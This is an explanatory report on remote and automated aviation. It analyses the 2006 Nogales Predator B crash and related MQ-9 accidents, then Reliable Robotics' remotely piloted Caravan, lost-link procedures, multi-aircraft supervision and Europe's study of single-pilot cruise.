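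Failures often share a cause. A faulty software update, a storm or a problem with the mobile network could stop several trains at once. If five of the 40 trains stopped, the last would wait two hours before the operator began to move it. The railway could call in more operators if it had enough desks and enough people who knew the route. If the mobile network had caused the failures, extra operators would not help, and somebody would have to go out to each train.

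## Nogales 2006: an aircraft lost while control moved between consoles

Remote pilots also face failed equipment and lost links, but with the vehicle still in the air. On 25 April 2006, the crew of a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, accidentally cut off its engine's fuel when they switched control from one ground console to another. The aircraft was patrolling the Mexican border over southern Arizona at night for US Customs and Border Protection. It glided into a hillside near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody.

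The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had never before investigated an unmanned aircraft crash, according to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007). The pilot worked for General Atomics, which had built the aircraft and flew and maintained it for the border agency.

### One lever with two jobs

The ground control station had two almost identical consoles side by side. The pilot normally flew from the left one, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the right one. If the left console failed, the pilot could fly from the right one. This changed the function of the right console's levers, including the condition lever, which was the one that mattered at Nogales.

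| Position of the condition lever | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel flows to the engine | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Shuts off the fuel | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so the backup console would stop the engine as soon as it took control unless somebody moved the lever first.

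The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reproduces the five-item checklist for moving control between consoles: turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", then match the condition lever, the speed lever and the power lever to those on the other console. There should also have been a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. The border agency's procedure was to have an avionics technician act as the second pilot.

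### Two minutes without an answer

The pilot began his second two-hour turn of the night at 03:00. Soon afterwards, the lower screen on the left console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. The technician advised him to switch consoles, then found him on his mobile phone asking for support and repeated the advice.

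The pilot checked the stability system and the ignition, the first two items on the checklist, but he did this without using the checklist and missed the third item. He later told investigators that he had been in a hurry.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control moved to the right console, with its lever in the fuel cutoff position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appeared |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappeared |
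| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appeared, and the nose pitched up and then down |
| 03:35:03 | The station lost all data and video from the aircraft |
| 03:39:45 | Air traffic control lost the aircraft's transponder signal |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hit the ground |

The warning came four seconds after the switch but was easy to miss. On the left console, engine readings turned red on the pilot's main display when something was wrong. The right console didn't usually show these readings because a camera operator didn't need them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains that the warning appeared on another screen, among several other warnings in no order of urgency. The station also sounded an alarm, but it used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought they had lost the satellite connection.

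The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height, but he didn't know why. According to the technician, the pilot said the right console had locked up too, but recorded data later showed that it was working. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure.

Instead, the pilot and the technician decided to start the aircraft's lost-link routine, in which it would climb and follow a preset route while they worked out the problem. This would have been a sensible way to gain time if both consoles had really frozen. The technician switched off the ground equipment that carried the radio link, which is probably why all the data stopped at 03:35:03.

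The pilot's instructor arrived shortly afterwards, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. The crew had not noticed this for at least two minutes. The instructor tried to reconnect, but the aircraft was already too low for the line-of-sight radio to reach it.

The aircraft still had plenty of height when the technician cut the link. If it began its descent at its authorised altitude of 15,000 feet, it lost about 200 metres a minute on average and was still more than 4 km above sea level then.

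### Backups that depended on the engine

The lost-link routine could not make the aircraft climb without its engine running. On battery power, the aircraft shut down equipment to save electricity, including the satellite link that backed up the radio. Its automatic restart system worked only if the satellite system was running and the condition lever was forward, and the aircraft could not reopen its own fuel valve. The original fault had disabled the protection against it, as with the reverse detector in Yokohama.

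The battery-saving routine also shut down the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. The aircraft descended below the airspace reserved for it, and the pilot could not tell the controller where it was. The controller kept other aircraft out of the area down to the ground, but neither the pilot nor the controller declared an emergency.

Investigators also found that a pilot had set the lost-link plan's first altitude to 9,000 feet at the start of the mission, and that nobody had raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. The low setting probably made little difference at Nogales, since the aircraft could not have held either altitude without power, but it could have been dangerous in an ordinary loss of link.

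If nobody restored the link, the aircraft would follow a preset route until it ran out of fuel and crashed. A contractor had chosen that route using a satellite-image website, where some of the pictures were one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor the agency used any other method to check that the route avoided populated areas.

### Sixteen lockups

A logbook in the station recorded 16 lockups since 12 December 2005, about one every eight days. Nine had occurred in the three months before the crash, including two before take-off on the accident flight. Staff usually switched the system off and on again.

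On the day of the flight, technicians swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles because they had few spare parts. The NTSB objected that this might have moved the fault to the backup console. The left console then locked up again with the other card in it, so its original card may not have been the problem. Engineers tried to reproduce the lockups three weeks after the crash and failed.

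AIN's *UA accident investigation yields safety recommendations* (2007) reports that NTSB chairman Mark Rosenker asked why the lockups were possible when nobody would tolerate them in an ordinary cockpit. They were possible partly because the aircraft had not gone through the usual approval. The border agency could not certify that the aircraft was airworthy, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had temporarily waived the requirement, partly for national security reasons.

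### The missing instructor

The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed five of his 32 training items, including both handover items, and there was no simulator to practise in.

General Atomics had asked the border agency to approve the pilot anyway. An official who was still in training agreed verbally, on condition that an instructor was in the control station whenever the pilot flew. The instructor was in another building when the console failed. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative who reviewed the pilot's training refused to approve him.

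The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the instructor's absence. It listed the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance and the agency's inadequate oversight as contributing factors. The instructor's absence belongs among the main causes because he spotted the problem as soon as he saw the controls. If he had been in the room at 03:33, he would have had two minutes to push the lever forward before anyone cut the link.

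The NTSB's *Unmanned Aircraft Crash Near Nogales International Airport* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, 17 to the border agency and five to the FAA. The main ones were:

- **Consoles:** prevent accidental engine shutdowns, and rank warnings by urgency.
- **Lost link and lost power:** choose safer routes, keep the transponder running, and provide a way to restart the engine without the line-of-sight radio.
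- **Maintenance:** find out why the consoles lock up, and fix the causes of repeated faults before the next flight.
- **Crew:** train pilots properly in emergency procedures, and have a backup pilot or an equally safe substitute available.
- **Oversight:** plan for hazards in advance, hold regular reviews with air traffic controllers, record all operational conversations, and report incidents to the FAA.

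The request for a backup pilot reflected a concern that one person could handle a routine flight but not an emergency. The same concern applies to Reliable Robotics, an American company that plans to use one remote pilot for each cargo flight.

### The same lever in the Seychelles and at Syracuse

The condition lever was involved in another accident with the same type of aircraft, which the US Air Force calls the MQ-9. On 4 April 2012, a contractor flying one from the Seychelles forgot to raise the flaps after take-off. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a flap warning appeared 86 seconds into the flight. The pilot needed to move the flap lever to clear it, but eight seconds later he pulled the condition lever instead and stopped the engine.

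The sensor operator noticed the engine warning after another eight seconds. The pilot then followed the engine-failure drill, whose third step was to pull the condition lever further back. None of the three steps pilots had to memorize included checking whether the lever was still in the run position. The pilot turned back and tried to land but had not finished lowering the wheels. The aircraft bounced, skidded along the runway and crashed into the sea.

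In 2020, an Air Force pilot at Syracuse, New York, also mistook the fuel lever for the flap lever. The aircraft struck the ground 21 seconds after losing power. If the crew had needed eight seconds to notice, as the crew in the Seychelles did, they would have had 13 seconds to find the lever and restart the engine.

The Nogales aircraft stayed in the air for about 17 minutes after losing its fuel supply, so better displays and an instructor might well have saved it. At Syracuse, there was hardly any time to correct the mistake, so the displays and instructor would have had to prevent it.

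Pilots have confused other controls too. In another Predator crash in 2006, the pilot meant to raise the landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine about 500 feet up, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*.

### Is a checklist enough?

There is a reasonable case for blaming the pilot at Nogales. The checklist was at the console and had only five items. The autopilot was holding the aircraft's altitude, speed and heading, so he did not have to act within seconds when the screen froze. He made a phone call when he could have read the checklist instead.

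Carrigan, Long and colleagues take the opposite view in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, arguing that designers should allow for human error. In their account, the pilot suffered from mode confusion, much like the controllers in Kuala Lumpur, because he did not realise that a camera setting had become an engine setting. They wanted the equipment to give a warning and block the switch between consoles if the levers didn't match.

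They also criticise the NTSB for concentrating on the operators' errors. This is a fair criticism of its statement of probable cause, which begins with the pilot and doesn't mention the lever's design, but less so of its recommendations, the first of which was to change the equipment to prevent accidental shutdowns.

Carrigan and colleagues have the stronger argument, because even a good checklist will fail if people need it often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft needs 40 console switches a year and pilots forget the lever once in 100 switches. If the lever is always in the middle, the engine will stop about once every two and a half years, or four times a year across a fleet of ten. Fixing the lockups would also have helped a great deal, by making console switches rare.

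The manufacturer had good reason to know about the danger. In July 2004, the crew of an Altair, a very similar General Atomics aircraft that the US Coast Guard was operating, switched positions and cut off the fuel. The engine stopped, but they restarted it. A checklist was then acceptable as a temporary measure while engineers changed the console, but the same kind of shutdown happened again 21 months later.

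Checklists can also cause problems. In a 2016 accident over the Nevada Test and Training Range, the U.S. Air Force found that an MQ-9 pilot had given priority to finishing the handover checklist and missed warnings that the aircraft was slowing towards a stall. It spiralled into the ground. Removing steps that equipment could do by itself would help pilots who pay too little attention to the checklist, as at Nogales, as well as those who need to stop it and fly the aircraft.

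A design change proposed after the Nogales accident would block pilots from switching control between consoles whenever the levers were in different positions. In October 2007, the NTSB could not assess the change because the border agency and General Atomics had not released the details. With a simple block, a faulty lever sensor could prevent a pilot from taking control when the other console had failed. It might be safer to allow the switch but have the aircraft keep its last fuel setting until the pilot moves the new lever to match.

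Neither change would have prevented the accidents in the Seychelles or at Syracuse, where the pilot moved the lever on the console that was already in control. The lever in the Seychelles had a detent, a notch that a pilot can feel, but this did not stop him. Designers could fit a guard that the pilot has to lift, or require confirmation before the system cuts the fuel just after take-off. Either would delay the fuel cut-off by a second or two in an engine fire, but that seems acceptable on an aircraft with nobody on board.

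### What the rules now cover

Freight News' *Progress safety requirements remotely piloted aircraft* (2021) reports that ICAO's international certification standards cover the remote pilot station, including the console, as well as the aircraft, and apply from 26 November 2026. The part of ICAO's *Annex 6* on remotely piloted aircraft covers maintenance and remote flight crews, and ICAO requires operators to hold a certificate similar to an airline's. These standards address several of the weaknesses at Nogales, where the agency had no documented maintenance programme and the pilot had only an irregular verbal approval.

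The operating standards would not necessarily apply to a similar flight today. They are for international flights, and the Predator was on a domestic government mission, over which the FAA had only limited authority.

ICAO defines handover as a transfer between stations, which could also leave a gap, because both consoles at Nogales were in the same station. A regulator who read the definition narrowly might closely examine handovers between distant stations but overlook a switch between two consoles in the same room. A manufacturer could test for the Nogales fault by putting every lever on the backup console in its worst position, switching control in a simulator, and checking that the engine keeps running.

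## Reliable Robotics' cargo aircraft: one remote pilot for each flight

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company founded in 2017, is building a system in which computers move the aircraft's controls on a remote pilot's instructions. The pilot at Nogales, by contrast, had to match the engine levers by hand when he changed consoles. The company fits the system to the Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that carries parcels and medical supplies to small American towns, often with only one pilot.

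### What the remote pilot does

The computers taxi the aircraft, take off, follow the route and land. The remote pilot gives high-level commands, talks to air traffic control and remains responsible for the flight. For example, if a controller tells the flight to climb to 9,000 feet, the pilot reads the instruction back and enters the new altitude, and the computers fly the climb.

A pilot who works this way has no manual flying skill to lose through lack of practice, but also can't fly the aircraft by hand in an emergency. The computers therefore have to handle every failure that an onboard pilot would handle by flying manually.

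The aircraft also needs a substitute for a pilot looking out of the window. Reliable Robotics describes a system that combines radar, a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast, and equipment that queries their transponders. An onboard computer runs collision-avoidance software called ACAS Xu, and the remote pilot sees the traffic on a display.

The radar matters because many aircraft do not broadcast their positions. In testimony to Congress in late 2025, Reliable Robotics cited a government finding that only 71% of registered US aircraft had working equipment to do so, leaving about 65,000 without it. Gliders and balloons don't have to carry it. The company also asked Congress to speed up work on the ACAS X family of software, including improvements to ACAS Xu for use closer to airports, where every cargo flight begins and ends.

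### From Hollister to Albuquerque

On 21 November 2023, a Cessna Caravan flew for about 12 minutes at Hollister, California, with nobody on board. A remote pilot, Danah Tommalieh, supervised it from Mountain View, 50 miles away. FlightGlobal (2023) reports that the FAA observed the flight, which passed over a populated area. The aircraft taxied, took off and landed without human intervention, according to AIN's *Reliable Robotics Flies Cessna Caravan Without a Pilot on Board* (2023).

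The flight showed that Reliable Robotics could automate all of a short trip in the Caravan, an ordinary civil cargo aircraft. It gave little evidence about how the system would handle bad weather, heavy traffic or equipment failures. The company called the flight a first for aviation (Reliable Robotics, 2023), which is true only in a narrow sense because the Predator B had been flying with nobody on board for years.

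In the summer of 2023, Reliable Robotics flew three tests in busy controlled airspace with a pilot in the cockpit. NASA describes another test at Hollister, in which a remote pilot in Mountain View directed the aircraft while a safety pilot sat on board.

In March 2026, the FAA chose Reliable Robotics and the City of Albuquerque for one of eight projects in the national Electric Vertical Takeoff and Landing Integration Pilot Program. Despite the program's name, the Caravan burns jet fuel and needs a runway. The FAA will use data from the projects to develop new regulations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

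The company owns a small Albuquerque cargo airline with six Caravans. Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026) gives the planned routes, to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

Cargo Newswire expected the first flights in August (*Reliable Robotics Advances Autonomous Regional Air Cargo Future Through FAA Pilot Program*, 2026), but the FAA did not announce one until 19 October, and that flight had taken place the week before. Ryan (2026) points out in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* that the FAA did not say how long the flight lasted or whether a safety pilot was on board. There probably was a safety pilot, because Reliable Robotics publicised its empty cockpit in 2023 and would have had every reason to do so again if the cockpit had been empty this time.

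The airport is a harder setting than Hollister because it is New Mexico's largest commercial airport and military aircraft also use it. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the programme runs for three years and could include commercial cargo flights before the FAA certifies the system. Robert Rose, the company's chief executive, said the work was "clearing a major hurdle toward commercial operations". The FAA's administrator said only that every test flight provides critical data.

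### A certificate with a pilot on board first

Reliable Robotics is asking the FAA to approve a modification to an existing aircraft, which is simpler than certifying a new one. The FAA accepted the company's certification plan in July 2023. Reliable Robotics says the plan needs no exemptions from existing rules and no special conditions, which are extra rules the FAA writes for unusual designs.

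That should save time because the company and the FAA do not have to negotiate new rules before testing can begin, but the tests are no easier to pass.

By late 2025, the company said, the FAA had agreed to three things:

- the certification basis, which lists the rules the system must meet
- the detailed plans for showing that it meets them
- the means of compliance, which are the kinds of test and analysis that will count as proof

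These settle what the company has to prove and how, but they are not a finding that the system is safe. The FAA will make that finding when it issues the certificate. It had not done so by October 2026, when *Reliable Robotics Raises $115M, Valuation Tops $1 Billion* (Comoglio, 2026) reported on the company's latest funding. FlightGlobal had reported in 2023 that certification would take 18 to 24 months, so by October 2026 certification was at least 15 months behind that estimate.

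The first approval would be for flights with a pilot on board. Remote operation would come later and require more parts of the FAA to agree. One office certifies equipment such as flight computers, while others oversee airlines and run air traffic control. The company told Congress that its airline would fly remotely piloted cargo in controlled airspace within two years, or by about the end of 2027.

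Flying with a pilot first is a sensible way to collect evidence, provided the airline records every time the pilot steps in and works out what would have happened if the pilot hadn't. It also puts the pilot in the position Bainbridge described, watching a machine that rarely needs help. If the pilot missed a problem, the records would make the automation look better than it is.

### How often may the equipment fail?

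Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur according to how severe its effects would be. FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E (2011), sorts the aircraft into four classes. A turboprop of the Caravan's weight, about 8,000 pounds, falls into the third.

| Effect of a failure | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
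| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 100 million |

For catastrophic failures, the limit ranges from 1 in a million per flight hour for the simplest light aircraft to 1 in a billion for the heaviest class. Each limit applies to one kind of failure at a time. If an aircraft's limit were 1 in 100 million and it had ten possible catastrophic failures exactly at that limit, it could suffer one of them every 10 million flight hours on average.

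No company can show by test flying alone that it meets this limit. It would need about 300 million flight hours without a catastrophic failure to be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for Britain's unattended trains. Six Caravans each flying 1,000 hours a year would take 50,000 years to fly that many.

Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and that the aircraft has two and can fly with either. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which just meets the limit. But if 1% of failures affect both computers, perhaps because they run the same faulty software, the aircraft will lose both once in a million hours, which is a hundred times too often. Designers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure, such as the broken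 wire in Yokohama.

Removing the pilot can also move a failure to a different row of the table. Losing the automation might be a major failure when a pilot on board could take over and land. It could be catastrophic with nobody on board, and the limit would then be 1,000 times stricter. Equipment that satisfied the FAA in the first stage might not be good enough for the second unless the company had designed it for an empty cockpit from the start.

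The guidance also defines a catastrophic failure mainly by deaths among the people on board. When nobody is on board, the danger is to people on the ground and in other aircraft. The same fault could kill many people over Albuquerque but might kill nobody over the desert, so the FAA has to decide how much the route should affect the target.

### When the link drops

The remote pilot's commands travel to the aircraft over a data link, and information about the flight comes back. The FAA treats the failure of either direction as a lost link. After that, the aircraft follows a plan that somebody loaded beforehand. A typical sequence would be:

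1. **The aircraft decides that the link has gone.** Short interruptions are normal, so designers have to choose how long it should wait. At 300 km/h, a Caravan covers 2.5 km in 30 seconds.
2. **Its transponder changes code.** Code 7400 means a lost link and appears on the controller's screen. FAA's *N JO 7110.724* (2016) warns that some aircraft send 7600 instead, the code for a failed radio, and tells controllers to keep treating each such case as a lost link.
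3. **It flies the planned route.** CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for flying instructors, lists what the plan should contain: a route, altitudes, places to circle, communication procedures, and points at which to end the flight if nobody can recover the aircraft.
4. **The controller finds out where it is going.** The code does not give the route. The controller needs it from the remote pilot or from a plan agreed in advance, and then moves other aircraft out of the way.
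5. **The remote pilot helps by telephone.** They can tell the controller the next turn, the fuel remaining and the intended airport, and try to restore the link or switch to a backup. They cannot change the route.
6. **The aircraft lands, or the link returns.** If it returns, the pilot has to check what the aircraft is doing and agree the next step with the controller before sending a command.

If the Caravan loses its link, it should be safer than the Nogales Predator because it can land itself at an airport. The Predator's plan would have kept it flying until it ran out of fuel. The worst case is a lost link combined with another failure, such as the stopped engine at Nogales.

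Telephone contact matters because a remote pilot's radio calls often go through the aircraft, and losing the link then cuts off the voice channel as well. Reliable Robotics has asked Congress for a ground network that would connect remote pilots and controllers directly. It wants a "party line" so that other users can hear the calls, as pilots do on the radio now.

Collision avoidance can conflict with the plan. The Caravan's onboard equipment resolves traffic conflicts by itself, according to the airport's announcement. Without a link, the aircraft could still turn away from a glider, but it would then leave the route that the controller was keeping clear, and the remote pilot might not be able to explain why.

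Official procedures are still incomplete. RTCA, an American standards body, has published lost-link guidance called DO-400, which resembles the existing procedures for a failed radio. Unmanned Airspace, drawing on a blog post by Reliable Robotics, reported that the FAA still had to consider it formally. Lost-link transponder codes also differ between countries. Britain has adopted 7400, but ICAO had not recognised it, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*. This would matter little on a domestic flight such as Albuquerque to Durango, but much more on an international one.

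NASA researchers have tested lost-link procedures for regional cargo aircraft in a computer simulation. In *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, they flew the simulated aircraft among recordings of about 4,700 real flights from one day in January 2022 and counted how many recorded aircraft each one came too close to. Recorded aircraft can't move aside, so the count probably overstates the danger when a controller is directing traffic. It is weaker evidence of whether the controller would have time to move them.

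NASA has also hired Reliable Robotics to test lost links and poor satellite navigation in real flights near airports. The company plans to make the last of these flights with no pilot on board. The navigation tests are particularly useful because an aircraft that has lost its link must know where it is to follow its planned route.

### Why companies want one pilot for several aircraft

Moving a pilot from the cockpit to an office does not reduce the number of pilots if each flight still needs one. It might save some travel and waiting time, but the big saving comes from having each pilot supervise several aircraft. Annie Cheng, a manager at the air taxi company Wisk, told Brinkmann, a reporter for Aerospace America, that this "lowers the operating costs".

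Most of that saving comes from the first few aircraft added per pilot. With *N* aircraft per pilot, each flight needs 1/*N* of a pilot, so going from one aircraft to three cuts pilot time per flight by 67%, and going to four cuts it by 75%. Going to ten saves only another 15 percentage points. Companies therefore have less reason to push for high numbers, unless pilots are very scarce.

Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, estimated how busy the radio alone would keep a pilot. They used recordings from an earlier NASA simulation in which 12 licensed pilots each managed four or twelve air taxis around San Francisco Bay. An average call took about 14 seconds. If calls arrive at random and each takes *s* seconds on average, and the pilot is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, a new call waits on average

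*ρs* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

With four aircraft, *ρ* was 0.284 and *s* was 14.7, which gives 5.8 seconds. The wait grows quickly as *ρ* approaches 1.

| Aircraft per pilot | Share of time on radio calls | Average wait for a call to start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

Saephan and Sadler assumed that pilots switch instantly from one aircraft to the next and do nothing except make calls, so real waits would be longer. In the simulation, pilots with twelve aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the scale. Pilots often used the wrong call sign or frequency, even with four aircraft.

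In the same model, a pilot with only one aircraft would be busy about 7% of the time. A cargo flight probably needs even fewer calls than an air taxi crossing several control zones. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which people performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. Having one pilot per flight leaves the most attention for an emergency, but boredom may reduce that attention.

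### When two aircraft need help at once

The main safety problem, which averages don't show, is that an emergency on one aircraft could keep the pilot from attending to the others. With four air taxis, a call comes up about every 53 seconds. If one aircraft had an emergency that took all of the pilot's attention for five minutes, the other three would need about four calls in that time, and their controllers would be waiting for answers.

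*Initial Study of Tailored Trajectory Management*, by Thipphavong, Lauderdale and colleagues, examined five simulated Caravan cargo flights arriving at Fort Worth about 20 minutes apart. On three occasions in two and a half hours, more than one of them needed to change course to avoid traffic. A single pilot supervising them might then have had to talk to different controllers on different frequencies. Software that checked for traffic further ahead reduced these occasions to two, or to one with the widest safety margins. The simulation had no wind, weather or human pilots, and a real thunderstorm could easily affect all five flights at once.

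People seem to handle such moments one problem at a time. In research by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology, presented in January 2026 and reported by Aerospace America, operators said they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would rely on automation for the routine work. They thought ten aircraft would seriously reduce their attention, and the researchers concluded that going from four to ten would change the task fundamentally. The findings don't establish a limit of four, although one consultant in the audience drew that conclusion. The operators were judging still pictures of a ten-aircraft display, and Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

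In July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that one supervisor could manage three aircraft in a simulation with NASA and real air traffic controllers. The scenarios included more than one emergency at a time. The company measured workload and response times but published no figures, and it would not tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. Outsiders therefore can't tell how easily the supervisors managed.

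An overloaded pilot could hand an aircraft to a colleague. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, asked 13 pilots, controllers and a dispatcher how this should work. The pilots usually preferred to keep the aircraft that was in trouble and hand off the normal ones, because a colleague would need longer to understand a flight that was going wrong. They made an exception when the normal aircraft was in busy airspace near an airport. The group did not agree on when legal responsibility should pass.

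Most of the group did not favour keeping spare pilots on standby, because that would use staff inefficiently. The central difficulty is that a handover helps only if somebody has time to accept it, but every pilot an airline keeps free reduces the saving. After Nogales, the NTSB wanted a backup pilot or substitute available even for one aircraft.

### What regulators allow

American rules for small drones normally forbid one person from flying several at once. Delivery companies can get separate approval, and Saephan and Sadler counted five that had permission by November 2024 for a few pilots to manage many drones in limited areas. A delivery drone is small, so its crash usually does much less damage than a Caravan's would. It also tends to fly low and away from airliners, so its pilot seldom needs to speak to a controller.

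No comparable approval seems to exist for large cargo aircraft. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) collects ideas from a working group of officials and companies. The group considered ways to avoid radio calls altogether, such as using airspace that controllers approve in advance. It also considered letting an operation switch to one dedicated pilot per aircraft when necessary. The group did not reach a consensus and thought it needed more research before recommending anything.

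Reliable Robotics' plan for one pilot per flight avoids this dispute for now. It is also easier to justify to the FAA because each pilot is responsible for only one aircraft.

### Elroy Air, Joby, Merlin and China

Elroy Air flew a remotely piloted aircraft in the American pilot programme before Reliable Robotics did. In August 2026, FAA (2026) announced the flight, which Elroy's hybrid-electric cargo aircraft made at Houma in Louisiana. Elroy is developing a new aircraft, whereas Reliable's converted Caravan uses an airframe and engine with a long service record.

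Joby, another air taxi company, has also automated a Caravan. The aircraft flew 3,199 miles across the United States in September with a safety pilot on board who made no control inputs, according to *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026). This much longer flight is good evidence that the automation can handle normal flights. The 12-minute Hollister flight was a stricter test of confidence in the automation, because nobody was in the cockpit to take over.

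Merlin, a Boston company, sought its first approval in New Zealand. In 2023 it agreed with the country's Civil Aviation Authority on the certification basis for its automated pilot, and it hoped the FAA would then accept the result. Merlin also begins with a pilot on board, and its plans to fly without one are military for now. Ryan (2026), in *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept*, describes a proposed aircraft that would carry about 6,000 pounds of supplies with no crew.

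Chinese companies have built large cargo drones from scratch. In August 2024, Tengden flew a twin-engine model for about 20 minutes in Sichuan. It is designed to carry two tonnes, somewhat more than a Caravan can. Like the flight at Hollister, this first flight is little evidence of how the aircraft would perform in daily service.

### The pilots' objections

Pilots' associations object to remote operation mainly because a pilot on board does not depend on a data link. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, has argued that links can fail, lag or come under attack. Pilots on board can also feel a vibration, smell smoke or see a storm that the sensors have missed. The union uses similar arguments against smaller crews on airliners.

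Reliable Robotics replies that its system will prevent the most common causes of fatal accidents. Automation can prevent some of them, such as flying a working aircraft into a hillside. But the company's claim is a forecast, and the FAA has not endorsed it. Both sides also have an interest in the debate, since the company wants to sell its product and the union wants to protect jobs.

The comparison also depends on the aircraft. An airliner has two pilots, while a cargo Caravan often has one, who may be tired and flying at night in bad weather. If that pilot collapses, nobody else on board can land the plane. A Caravan that lands itself would remove that danger, and if it flew empty, no pilot would be on board to be killed in a crash.

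The company could get much of this benefit by keeping the pilot on board with the new automation, which the first certificate would allow. That would answer the union's objection about the link, because a pilot would still be on board if the link failed. But it would leave a pilot at risk on every flight, and it would not let one pilot handle several aircraft.

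## Europe's study of airliners flown by one pilot while the other rests

Airbus and Dassault also want to combine new automation with pilots on board, but in airliners. Under their plan, one of the two pilots could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Travel Tomorrow, a travel news site, reports that the two manufacturers applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022. EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, and the group finished it in June 2025.

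### Up to 150 minutes alone

Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. During the cruise, one could rest for up to about 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and hear a briefing. The autopilot would have to be on, with no relevant failures and no trouble expected from weather or closed airspace. If that changed, or if the work became too much for one person, the pilot at the controls would call the other back.

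On an ordinary two-pilot flight, one pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and should then wait another 20 minutes before taking control. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots who rest in turn, so two are normally at the controls. The new plan would leave one pilot alone for more than twice as long as a nap does, and the other might be in a bed outside the cockpit.

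EASA asked whether flying with one pilot while the other rests could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout. Britain's rail regulator applies a similar test to unattended trains. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined what would change with only one pilot at the controls in 25 situations, including turbulence, fuel leaks and unruly passengers. They also drew on two simulator experiments.

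### A sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure

In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report that all 18 pilots were men and that the captains had between 11,500 and 22,500 flying hours. The captain always rested while a colleague, usually a senior first officer, flew. This let the researchers see when a more junior pilot would call the captain.

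The captains waited awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar, knowing that something would go wrong. When the flying pilot pressed a call button, a researcher brought the captain back. This was supposed to take about two minutes, but it took between 1 minute 9 seconds and 3 minutes 39 seconds.

For 15 minutes after the call, the captain could look at the displays and listen to a briefing but could not operate anything or help make decisions. This rule simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking.

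Each crew flew two scenarios. In the first, on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew called about a dizzy passenger. Ten minutes later he was unconscious, and ten minutes after that he seemed to be recovering. Finally, a doctor on board asked the crew to land as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, got worse until the airport closed. The pilot flying alone received the notice about Lisbon on paper, so the captain would know about it only if the pilot mentioned it or the captain found the paper.

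In the second scenario, a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated and the flying pilot had to switch off its pumps. As soon as the captain sat down, the other system began to lose fluid. The autopilot still worked, but the aircraft now relied on its electrical backup to move the control surfaces and needed a longer runway.

### Workload and awareness

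The pilots rated how much mental effort each part of the flight took, from 0 to 10. They also answered questions about their awareness of the situation, which gave a score from 4 to 70.

| Typical rating | Until the captain could help | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot's mental effort, sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Flying pilot's mental effort, hydraulic failure | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Flying pilot's awareness, sick passenger | 39.0 | 44.7 |
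| Flying pilot's awareness, hydraulic failure | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| Captain's awareness, sick passenger | 49.6 | 48.3 |
| Captain's awareness, hydraulic failure | 46.9 | 38.6 |

Most pilots could manage the sick passenger alone without much effort. The hydraulic failure was much harder. Two pilots gave it the maximum score of 10 while they were alone or waiting for the captain to help, but two others scored it zero. The pilots thought the failure would have been far more difficult to handle in an older Airbus with less automation, so the results may understate the difficulty in other types of aircraft.

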